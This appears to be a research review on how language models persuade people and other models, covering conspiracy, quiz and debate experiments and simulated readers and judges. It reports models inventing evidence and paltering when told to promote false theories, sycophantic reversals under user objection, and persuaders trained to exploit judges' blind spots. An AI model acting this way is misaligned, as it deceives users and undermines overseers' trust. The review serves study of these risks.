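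Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that humans lean towards the peripheral route and models towards the central one. But the routes describe how a reader thinks, and no human reader took part in these conversations. Suppose someone glances at Ruth's leaflet, sees a formula for braking distance, and agrees because the writer must know about traffic. That reader has taken the peripheral route, even though the text is logical. Another reader might take the central route in response to an emotional appeal, if a photograph of a child beside a busy road prompts her to find out how often children are hurt on such roads.

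Abundant evidence can itself act as a cue, as the number of arguments may have done in Chaiken's experiment, and it can also make scrutiny harder. Conversations in the political experiments lasted about nine minutes on average, and GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts. At that rate, a person in a nine-minute conversation would have had about 20 seconds per claim, including the time to read the rest of the text and type replies, and few people could check a claim about hospital waiting times that quickly.

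Some evidence suggests that people were thinking about what the models told them. The effects on conspiracy beliefs lasted, and in one of the 2024 experiments they were about 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in people's agreement that beliefs should change in response to evidence. But participants reported this agreement about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

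Other evidence is less favourable. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to make people think harder about controversial political issues by having them interact with a model. These interactions were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. That would be surprising if thinking more about good arguments changed people's minds, but the interactions may not have made people think harder.

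Removing the facts from a language model's message cannot show whether it persuades by evidence or by manner, because readers who weigh the facts and readers who are merely impressed by them will both be less persuaded. Researchers could distinguish the two groups by keeping the number of claims the same and changing how well they support the conclusion, since only readers who weigh the claims should respond to that change.

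### Stafford's case for welcoming persuasive models

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, argues that the studies by Hackenburg and Lin and their colleagues are good news. Models seem to persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and not by the hidden tricks for controlling minds that people had feared they would discover. Evidence and argument also work better than the techniques that psychologists had recommended. Stafford thinks this reflects well on human rationality. He adds that people who hear a chatbot argue for one side will usually hear the other side too, and that whatever led them to their original belief will still be there after the conversation.

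He compares models to books. Books persuade with facts and arguments, and people have been able to fill them with lies for centuries. Readers have managed by learning which books to trust, and by relying on discussion, the media and fact-checkers. As long as those institutions work, the side whose case best fits the truth should have an advantage in the long run.

Stafford underrates how persuasive models are. He writes that they did not clearly outperform a static message, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. He also doubted that models persuade at a superhuman level, and they have since beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. But his argument is mainly about the means models use to persuade, and a model can outperform humans using the same means they do.

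He considers the pessimistic possibility that political campaigns will compete to find, distort or invent facts for their models to use. He says the decline in accuracy resembles what philosophers call bullshit, speech chosen for how it sounds without regard to whether it is true. He answers that people will stop trusting models that mislead them, and that those models will then lose their power to persuade.

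This answer requires people to find out that they have been misled. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up. Someone who hears seven inaccurate claims in a conversation and notices none of them has no reason to trust the model less next time. People's own vigilance is therefore a weak safeguard, and Stafford's optimism depends mostly on journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns checking the claims and telling people what they find.

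## Whether persuasion favours true conclusions

Stafford expects the side whose case best fits the truth to have an advantage in the long run. If belief change tracks argument quality, some of that advantage should appear even in a single conversation. True conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones, so people who argue for them should usually have better arguments, and those arguments should change beliefs more. A *truth advantage* is a greater persuasive effect for true conclusions than for false ones, other things being equal.

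This inference can fail, because a false conclusion can have good evidence for it and people can argue badly for a true one. In the year-long trial of the 20-mile limit, injuries had a 60 per cent chance of falling if the limit works and a 20 per cent chance if it makes no difference. So if the limit makes no difference, one trial in five will still produce good evidence that it works. A resident who reads about one of these misleading trials and goes from 50 to 75 per cent confident that the limit works has responded correctly to the evidence but is now further from the truth.

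The gap matters less across many cases. Suppose residents of many cities start out 50 per cent confident that the limit works, and each reads the result of a local trial, whatever it is. Their confidence should rise to 75 per cent if injuries fell and drop to 33 per cent if they didn't. Average confidence will then be 58 per cent if the limit works and 42 per cent if it doesn't. Good reasoning therefore produces a truth advantage on average, provided that people hear the results whichever way they come out, but persuaders choose which results to report.

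### Arguing for and against the same theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compares persuasion for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, which left room for belief to rise or fall. A model then argued either for or against the theory, chosen at random. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

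In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a truth advantage of at most about 1 point. Results were similar in the second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9.

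People also thought better of the misleading arguments. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). Yet 26.5 per cent of the checked claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8 per cent of those against. People also said they had learned more from the model that argued for the theory and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it.

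These ratings don't necessarily mean that people prefer bad arguments. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so arguments against a theory also implied that they had been wrong to take it seriously. Evidence for a conspiracy theory is also more likely to be new to people than the official account, and invented evidence is bound to be new. But a researcher who judged the arguments by belief shifts or ratings would have found no difference or picked the wrong side.

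### Large shifts and corrections

Large changes in belief favoured the truth in a way that the averages do not show. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might be true, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely. Costello and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but they found it again in the fourth experiment. The pattern would make sense if many false theories face a decisive objection, such as the absence of a document that the theory says exists, while few have anything close to a decisive proof.

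Corrections also reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have lied, and then talked to another model that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where they had started.

This reversal is weaker evidence of a truth advantage than it may seem, because nobody tried the opposite treatment, in which a second model tells people that the first one lied when it argued *against* the theory. The fourth experiment came closer. People who had heard the case against a theory also had a follow-up conversation about any false claims in it, and their belief stayed down, as we would expect if the case against the theory depended less on false claims than the case for it. People do give up beliefs that rest on falsehoods once someone identifies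 the falsehoods, but in these experiments the researchers arranged the corrections.

### Misleading people with true statements

The third experiment changed what the model could say. The researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and 818 people talked to it. The results of the first three experiments were:

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against | Rise in belief, arguing for | Fall in belief, arguing against |
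|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The instruction barely changed the effect of arguing against the theories, but it removed more than half the effect of arguing for them. Part of the reason is that the model failed to argue for the theory in 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, or 64 per cent of its earlier effect. By these figures, its failures to argue for the theory explain roughly two-fifths of the drop from 11.9 points to 4.6, and weaker persuasion explains the rest.

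Costello and colleagues also compared only those conversations in which the model was willing to argue either side. The case for the theories was still 3.1 points less persuasive than the case against, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero. This is the study's best support for the view that people respond to evidence, because neither side could make things up and the side with less evidence persuaded less.

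Still, the accurate model persuaded some people of false theories, partly by *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Suppose a leaflet against the 20-mile limit says that six people were hurt on Elm Road in the year after the limit came in. That is true, but the writer leaves out that fifteen were hurt there the year before. A fact-checker who looked up the six injuries would find no error.

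The researchers distinguish an argument's *local* truth (whether each claim in it is true) from its *global* truth (whether its conclusion is true). An argument made mostly of true claims can still have a false conclusion. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that argued for conspiracy theories, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the rest.

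The street trials show why paltering can remove a truth advantage. A campaigner who knows the results of fifty trials can find one in which injuries fell, whether or not the limit works. If she reports only that trial, residents who mistake it for one picked at random will raise their confidence that the limit works from 50 to 75 per cent in either case. Residents who knew how she had chosen it should hardly change their confidence.

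### How the 2026 models differed

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models that were among the most capable at the time. The models had their normal safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
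| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to argue for a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, so belief fell. The other three models complied and raised belief by more than GPT-4o had. When told to argue against a theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Gemini was therefore more persuasive when arguing for the truth, while Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive when arguing against it. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini did, with less than half the share of false claims, which fits the earlier finding that false claims are no more convincing than true ones.

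GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote false theories. This gives the truth an advantage, but the advantage comes from the model's refusals rather than from its audience's ability to recognise bad arguments. A model that refused just as firmly to argue against a mistaken belief would favour that belief.

People's willingness to post publicly did favour the truth. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. The case for a theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, a change just short of statistical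 significance.

The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing false stories can damage their reputation. This fits their finding that the gap was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved towards the model's side. But if the explanation is right, posting is a poor sign of which argument people found better, since they may keep quiet about an unpopular theory to avoid embarrassment, even if it is true. Participants also only imagined posting and did not actually do it.

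### Quizzes with right and wrong answers

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of falsehood, and people seldom agree on which answer is right. Quiz questions avoid this problem. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a ten-question quiz, with two answers to choose from on each question and a reward for correct ones. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

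People chose Claude's answer 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. This looks like a large truth advantage, but people working alone already got 70.2 per cent of the questions right, so they would often have agreed with a truthful persuader without hearing a word. A fairer test compares their accuracy with that of people who worked alone. Liu and colleagues also ran a second study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and a partly different set of questions:

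| Persuader | Accuracy alone | After arguments for the right answer | After arguments for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

None of the three persuaders (Claude, DeepSeek and humans) was clearly more effective when arguing for the truth. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against it. Percentage points exaggerate the difference, since accuracy of 70 per cent has more room to fall than to rise. Claude's effects on the odds of a correct answer were almost the same size, multiplying them by 2.0 and dividing them by 1.9. The human persuaders' effects were nearly equal too (1.5 and 1.4), while DeepSeek's effect was larger for wrong answers (2.2) than for right ones (1.7).

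With each quiz question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong answers, while their agreement with its right answers hardly changed. Some people seem to have learned to distrust Claude. This fits Mercier's argument that listeners are vigilant, but their vigilance did not cancel Claude's effect within ten questions.

### Confidence and what conversation adds

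In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used harder questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. People got about half of them right on their own, so belief was more evenly split between true and false answers before any persuasion. Participants answered 30 questions, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for one of the two answers.

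When a model disagreed with someone, it won them over 81 per cent of the time if its answer was right and 71 per cent of the time if its answer was wrong. This average includes only conversations in which the model's earlier record could not explain the difference. The size of the truth advantage depended on how confident people had been. The researchers estimate that people switched answers this often:

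| Confidence before | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

The advantage was thus about 1 point among people who were unsure and 17 points among people who were confident. Of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence, 45 per cent were wrong. But people who were confidently right were harder to persuade than people who were confidently wrong, perhaps because they had reasons that held up in discussion. People who ask a chatbot a question are often unsure of the answer, and the estimated advantage for unsure people is close to zero.

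One comparison suggests that true answers have an advantage because of the arguments for them. In an experiment without feedback on who had been right, some people talked with the model and others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. On the first four questions, the model persuaded 81 per cent of people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Hints persuaded 25 per cent when they were true and 32 per cent when they were false. If the true answers had won only because they were more plausible, true hints should also have persuaded more people than false ones.

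But some of the advantage arises because persuaders argue badly for falsehoods, which doesn't require a discerning audience. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and reaches its full size on day 10, and people have to say when it was half that size (day 9). GPT-4.5, told to argue for day 5, conceded that it was wrong in 54 per cent of conversations. Across all the questions, models conceded in 8 per cent of the conversations where they defended a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. When Jones and colleagues left these concessions out, the overall truth advantage fell just short of significance, though its link with confidence remained.

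Human persuaders also did worse with false answers, winning 33 per cent of disagreements when defending one and 65 per cent when defending a true answer. The gap was widest, at 74 to 26 per cent, when they had to argue against their own original answer. It shrank to 56 to 43 per cent when they argued for that answer, so people who sincerely believed a falsehood defended it fairly well. The corresponding figures for models were 78 and 63 per cent, and the difference between models and humans could be due to chance. However, if better persuaders are also better at defending falsehoods, the advantage of defending a true answer may shrink as models improve.

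The experiments also tested whether people stop trusting a model that misleads them, as Stafford expects. A record of wrong answers made a model less persuasive only when people were told the correct answers. In a group told the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61 per cent on the fifth question, compared with 95 per cent for a model that had been right four times. In a group that was never told, the two models persuaded 89 and 90 per cent.

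### Explanations that don't support their verdict

All these persuaders could adapt what they said to the listener. In Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, 589 Americans instead read fixed texts by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They rated each news headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then revise their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong, and some participants also read an explanation of each verdict.

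A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

Danry and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more novel and stir more emotion. Alternatively, most people may already have leaned towards the right answer. On a scale of 1 to 5, someone who rates a true headline at 4 can rise by only 1 point after an honest explanation but can fall by 3 after a deceptive one. The larger shifts after deceptive explanations may then show only that people had more room to move in the wrong direction, rather than that lies were more convincing.

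The researchers also assessed which explanations were logically valid. "This headline is true because the senator has backed similar bills" is invalid, since she could have backed those bills without backing this one. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that people believed false headlines about 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

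So readers seem to discount some reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion, at least when that conclusion is false. But this doesn't put false conclusions at a lasting disadvantage, because a writer can make a deceptive explanation valid by inventing a better premise, as in Owen's leaflet.

The earlier version also shows that a study of truth can get facts wrong. It adds trivia questions, and its example of a true statement is that the black box in a plane is black. It classes the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The results above come from headlines, not trivia.

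### Hearing both sides

In most of these experiments, people heard only one side. Someone who hears only from the campaigner cannot know about the trials in which injuries stayed the same, but an opponent would have good reason to mention them. AI safety researchers have proposed debates between models for a similar reason. They hope that a second system that looks for mistakes in an expert system's answer could help a person check an answer they could not check alone.

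Early results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who heard two people debate chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for judges who heard one human adviser, who might be arguing for the right or the wrong answer. With AI debaters and advisers the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, so debate gave no benefit. The AI adviser of that time seems to have been unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, and only 74 per cent when it argued for the right answer.

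Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debate between models brought human judges to as much as 88 per cent accuracy on reading questions they would otherwise have struggled with. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But according to Jones and colleagues, the same study found that more persuasive models reduced the advantage of true answers when they advised a judge without an opponent. The effect of persuasiveness on accuracy can therefore depend on whether the persuader has an opponent.

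Those judges had little reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The judges could question them. Accuracy changed as follows:

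| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Debate clearly outperformed the adviser only for mainstream judges.

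The single adviser did have a truth advantage. Among the judges it disagreed with, it persuaded 75 per cent of those who had been wrong and 51 per cent of those who had been right. But more of them had been right, so it corrected 62 answers and changed 71 from right to wrong. Persuaders with a truth advantage can therefore still make an audience less accurate, if they argue for falsehoods as often as for truths and the audience already knows a good deal.

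Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so the judges with one adviser would have scored better by favouring neither answer.

Even after a debate, judges were wrong about three claims in ten. An opponent can point out an omission or a false statistic, but the judge still has to decide whom to believe. Rahman and colleagues also gave both debaters sources to cite, whereas outside a study one side may have far more resources than the other, or both may mislead. But of the arrangements in these studies, debate comes closest to giving people the whole record. When an opponent can supply what a persuader leaves out, the direction in which people change their minds is a better guide to the truth than it is after a conversation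 with one side.

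## Language models as simulated readers and judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and it would be unethical to test how many people a model could persuade to fall for a fraud. Researchers therefore increasingly use a second language model as the reader, and some use a third to rate the arguments. Deceiving a simulated reader harms nobody, and it can be tested against dozens of persuaders in a day.

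As a control, a researcher can also return a model to its starting point and show it Ruth's leaflet again without the braking distances, which is impossible with a person who has already read it. Experiments so far have found that models often change their answers for reasons other than the quality of the argument. If they changed their answers only in response to good reasons, their changes would be better evidence of argument quality than most people's are.

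### How a simulated test runs

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) describe a typical method in *Persuade Me if You Can*. One model tries to convince another of a claim. The second model rates its agreement beforehand, from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), and may revise its rating during the conversation. The persuader's score is the change in agreement divided by the largest change possible. A simulated reader that goes from 2 to 4 has moved two of a possible three points, so the persuader scores 0.67.

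Under Bayes' rule, this adjustment doesn't make different starting positions comparable, as it is meant to. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move readers who start at 10, 50 and 95 per cent about 17, 50 and 66 per cent of the way to 100 per cent.

Such tests also don't rank persuaders consistently. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the correlation between two tests' rankings averaged only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means unrelated orders.

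The tests set very different tasks. In some, a model argues for an opinion. In others, it plays a con artist asking for donations, or steers the reader into saying a codeword without noticing, which requires no argument. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that scores on tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, but scores on manipulation tests did not agree with those scores or with one another. Some models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero for each refusal, which lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter.

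### A reader with explicit beliefs

A simulated reader can stand in for people only if its beliefs change as theirs do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested whether simulated readers meet this condition using PersuasionTrace, a system that records what a real or simulated reader believes after every message. They also built a simulated reader whose beliefs form an explicit network. For example, the claim under discussion might be that social media are making people stupid, and a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The network specifies how probable the claim is if the related belief is true and if it is false.

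After each message, a language model splits the text into separate points and scores each for how strongly it supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility. A program turns these scores into a likelihood ratio. For a point that favours the persuader's side:

likelihood ratio = 1 + strength × 2 × (support − 0.5)

Strength combines the point's relevance with its rhetorical force, and support ranges from 0 to 1. The program then updates the network by Bayes' rule, and a language model writes the reader's reply.

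Suppose the reader is 50 per cent confident that short videos reduce attention spans. It gives the claim about social media a probability of 80 per cent if they do and 40 per cent if they don't, so its belief in the claim is 60 per cent. The persuader then cites a study of attention, which the language model scores at 0.9 for support and 0.5 for strength. These scores give a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which raises the reader's confidence that short videos reduce attention spans to 58 per cent and its belief in the claim to 63 per cent.

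This ratio describes how one kind of reader responds, which may differ from what the evidence warrants. Some of the simulated readers respond only to logic, some only to emotion and some only to credibility, so a dry statistic that persuades the first group has no effect on the second. The equation also does not discount repetition. Unless the language model gives repeated points a lower rating, making the same point four times would raise the belief about attention spans from 50 to 79 per cent, although the repeats add no evidence.

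Recording each step, however, can reveal errors that ratings taken only before and after a conversation would miss. Suppose a resident is 50 per cent confident that the 20-mile limit reduces injuries. She reads about the year-long street trial, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and moves to 62 per cent. The next message describes the same trial in other words, and she moves to 75 per cent. Her total shift is what the trial warrants, but she responded to the trial as if its ratio were 1.6, and to the repetition, which should have had a ratio of 1, as if it were 1.8.

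To make this comparison with PersuasionTrace, researchers would have to replace its ratios with ones based on the evidence itself. Moore and colleagues did not attempt this. Most of their claims were matters of opinion, for which it would be hard to agree on a ratio.

The simulated readers were meant to match people, and the evidence that they do is mixed. GPT-5.4 read conversations along with the reported beliefs and rated how human the readers seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0, the network reader 81.3 and an ordinary language model 64.7. But the rater was itself a language model, and the two simulations performed almost equally in a more direct test. Moore and colleagues started each simulated reader from a real person's beliefs and compared the results with people's actual responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network reader and 0.145 for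 the ordinary model. That test used a single claim, and they treat it as a pilot.

### Reasons, repetition and pressure

Moore and colleagues also tried a persuader that gave no reasons and only stated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Ordinary language models changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left a simulated reader's belief at about 3 per cent, while repeated assertion took it from the same starting point to 92 per cent.

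The choice of reader had a large effect on rankings. The repetitive persuader was compared with five leading models. It came second when the reader was an ordinary model, and first when the reader was a model with a description of the belief network in its prompt. With the network reader it came last, partly because a bare assertion contains little logic, emotion or credibility for the system to score. A researcher who relied on the ordinary models would have concluded that saying "this is true" is among the best arguments.

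*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested other kinds of pressure on six models, none of them among the most capable. A persuader argued for wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful speech. After each of four turns, the researchers asked the question again separately, because a model may reject an argument in conversation and still change its answer. Averaged across the three subjects, GPT-4o-mini kept its correct answer on 72 per cent of questions, and the small Llama 3.2 3B did so on 3.5 per cent.

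Adding statistics to the messages made GPT-4o-mini less resistant on medical questions (from 43 to 28 per cent) but made Mistral 7B more resistant (from 5 to 22 per cent). A model that accepts a false answer supported by statistics may be responding sensibly to apparent evidence, as Owen may have done. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem, its resistance fell by an average of 19 points, which is harder to defend because the arguments were the same.

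Asking for a confidence score with each answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Tests with simulated readers usually ask the model to state its agreement repeatedly, so asking may itself increase the shift in agreement.

A model can resist persuasion without judging arguments well. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to keep its correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments raised its resistance from 60 to 95 per cent. But every persuader in the study argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would have scored perfectly.

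A cleaner way to separate reasons from pressure is to keep the argument the same and change how it reaches the model. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, did this with 15 real court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. Each model first decided a case from the facts. The researchers then gave it an argument for the other side, either together with the facts, as if the case were new, or as a user's reply to the decision it had just made. The models changed their decisions this often:

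| Model | Argument given with the facts | Argument given as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 76% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 90% |

Claude changed its decision five times as often when the argument came as an objection from a user. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, a tendency to side with the user. A user's disagreement might be some evidence that the decision was wrong, but Claude had no reason to think this user knew any law. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek were less likely to change their decisions when they could see their earlier answer, which suggests the earlier answer anchored them.

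Models can also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures. Grok 4 then changed its answers to 27 per cent of questions about political issues, and GPT-5 to 13.5 per cent. GPT-5 changed more of its answers, 61 to 73 per cent depending on the technique, after ten rounds of deliberate persuasion about moral dilemmas and safety. Facts worked best, but appeals to empathy and endorsements by prominent people were nearly as effective.

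Persuasion also changed how models acted. In tasks where the choice of tool implied an opinion, such as picking plastic or reusable utensils, GPT-5 chose differently after persuasion in 40 to 44 per cent of cases. A model's change of answer can therefore have practical consequences, but acting on a new belief doesn't improve the reasons for it.

To test whether relevant information caused the changes after reading, Geng and colleagues hid the 10 to 200 sentences most related to each question. The changes mostly persisted, and the researchers concluded that a text's general framing matters more than specific information. The results for Grok 4 are less clear, because the related sentences alone changed its answers about as often as the full texts did. Those sentences were enough to cause a shift, even though they weren't necessary. A long political book may make the same case in so many ways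 that much of it remains after 200 sentences are hidden.

### Models as judges of arguments

A judge that hears both sides cannot just agree with whoever is speaking. In their main experiment, Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for each side of the 15 cases and tested 20 model versions as judges. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would have favoured each advocate about half the time. The strongest advocate instead beat the weakest in 63 to about 90 per cent of trials, depending on the judge.

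The judges were responding partly to legal content. When two copies of the same model argued against each other and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case, the informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons. But it won only 51 to 68 per cent of the debates, and the experiment could not show how much the judges relied on substance and how much on presentation.

Irrelevant changes also affected the verdicts. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the outcome in 11 per cent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 per cent with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5 nano seems to have been unable to tell the better argument from the worse one. It had looked unusually independent in the main experiment because it favoured strong advocates only slightly, but it changed its decision 82 per cent of the time when it received a single argument together with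 the facts.

Judges also differed in how often they favoured the advocate that made more separate arguments. That advocate won 59 per cent of the time with one version of Qwen3 8B, but only 43 per cent with one version of Gemini 3 Pro. A ranking of advocates may thus depend on whether the judge tends to favour more arguments or fewer.

One way to validate model judges is to compare them with experts. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, and both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance. A model could agree with only one of them on each of the other 80, so its average agreement with the two could not exceed 78 per cent. The graduates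 were also predicting which argument would persuade a judge, which is not necessarily the better argument.

The instructions for model judges also often confuse persuasiveness with argument quality. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a model rates the effectiveness of persuasion attempts from 1 to 5. A persuader gets a 3 for giving reasoned arguments, responding to concerns and being flexible. Only the first is mainly about how well the reasons support the conclusion, and a persuader could do all three while citing Owen's invented statistic.

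Judges may also differ in strictness. If one model scores every argument one point lower than another does, the two will still rank the arguments in the same order, but they will disagree about which ones pass. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the same judge for every argument. Differences in discernment are harder to correct for. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash separated sound comments from fallacious ones much more clearly than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

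A panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each miss a fifth of all flaws independently, all three will miss less than 1 per cent of flaws, but that share rises to a fifth if they all miss the same ones. Models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses, such as the leniency towards appeals to tradition that Nahar and colleagues found in all three of their models.

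Shared blind spots matter more when developers train persuaders to score well with such judges. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained persuaders in simulated settings using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn high scores. Even small models became significantly more persuasive in those settings. If repetition sways the simulated reader, as it swayed the ordinary models in Moore and colleagues' work, this training could make a persuader more repetitive.

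Using a judge to select replies can make a rare fallacy much more common. Suppose that one in twenty of a persuader's draft replies contains an appeal to tradition, and that the judge always scores such replies highest. If a developer generates twelve drafts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance that the chosen reply contains the fallacy rises from 5 to 46 per cent. Adding judges with the same weakness would not reduce that chance, but testing the judge beforehand on arguments with planted flaws could reveal the problem.

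## Whether a belief shift alone can show persuasion by good reasons

A model that gives in to repetition and a person who follows a proof can both end a conversation 12 points from where they began. The case against treating such a shift as a sign of good arguments has four steps:

1. Good arguments, bad arguments and cues can all produce the same belief shift.
2. If several causes could have produced a result, the result is not evidence for one of them unless the others are unlikely or something rules them out.
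3. A belief shift alone does not rule out bad arguments and cues or make them unlikely.
4. So a belief shift alone does not show that good reasons persuaded anyone.

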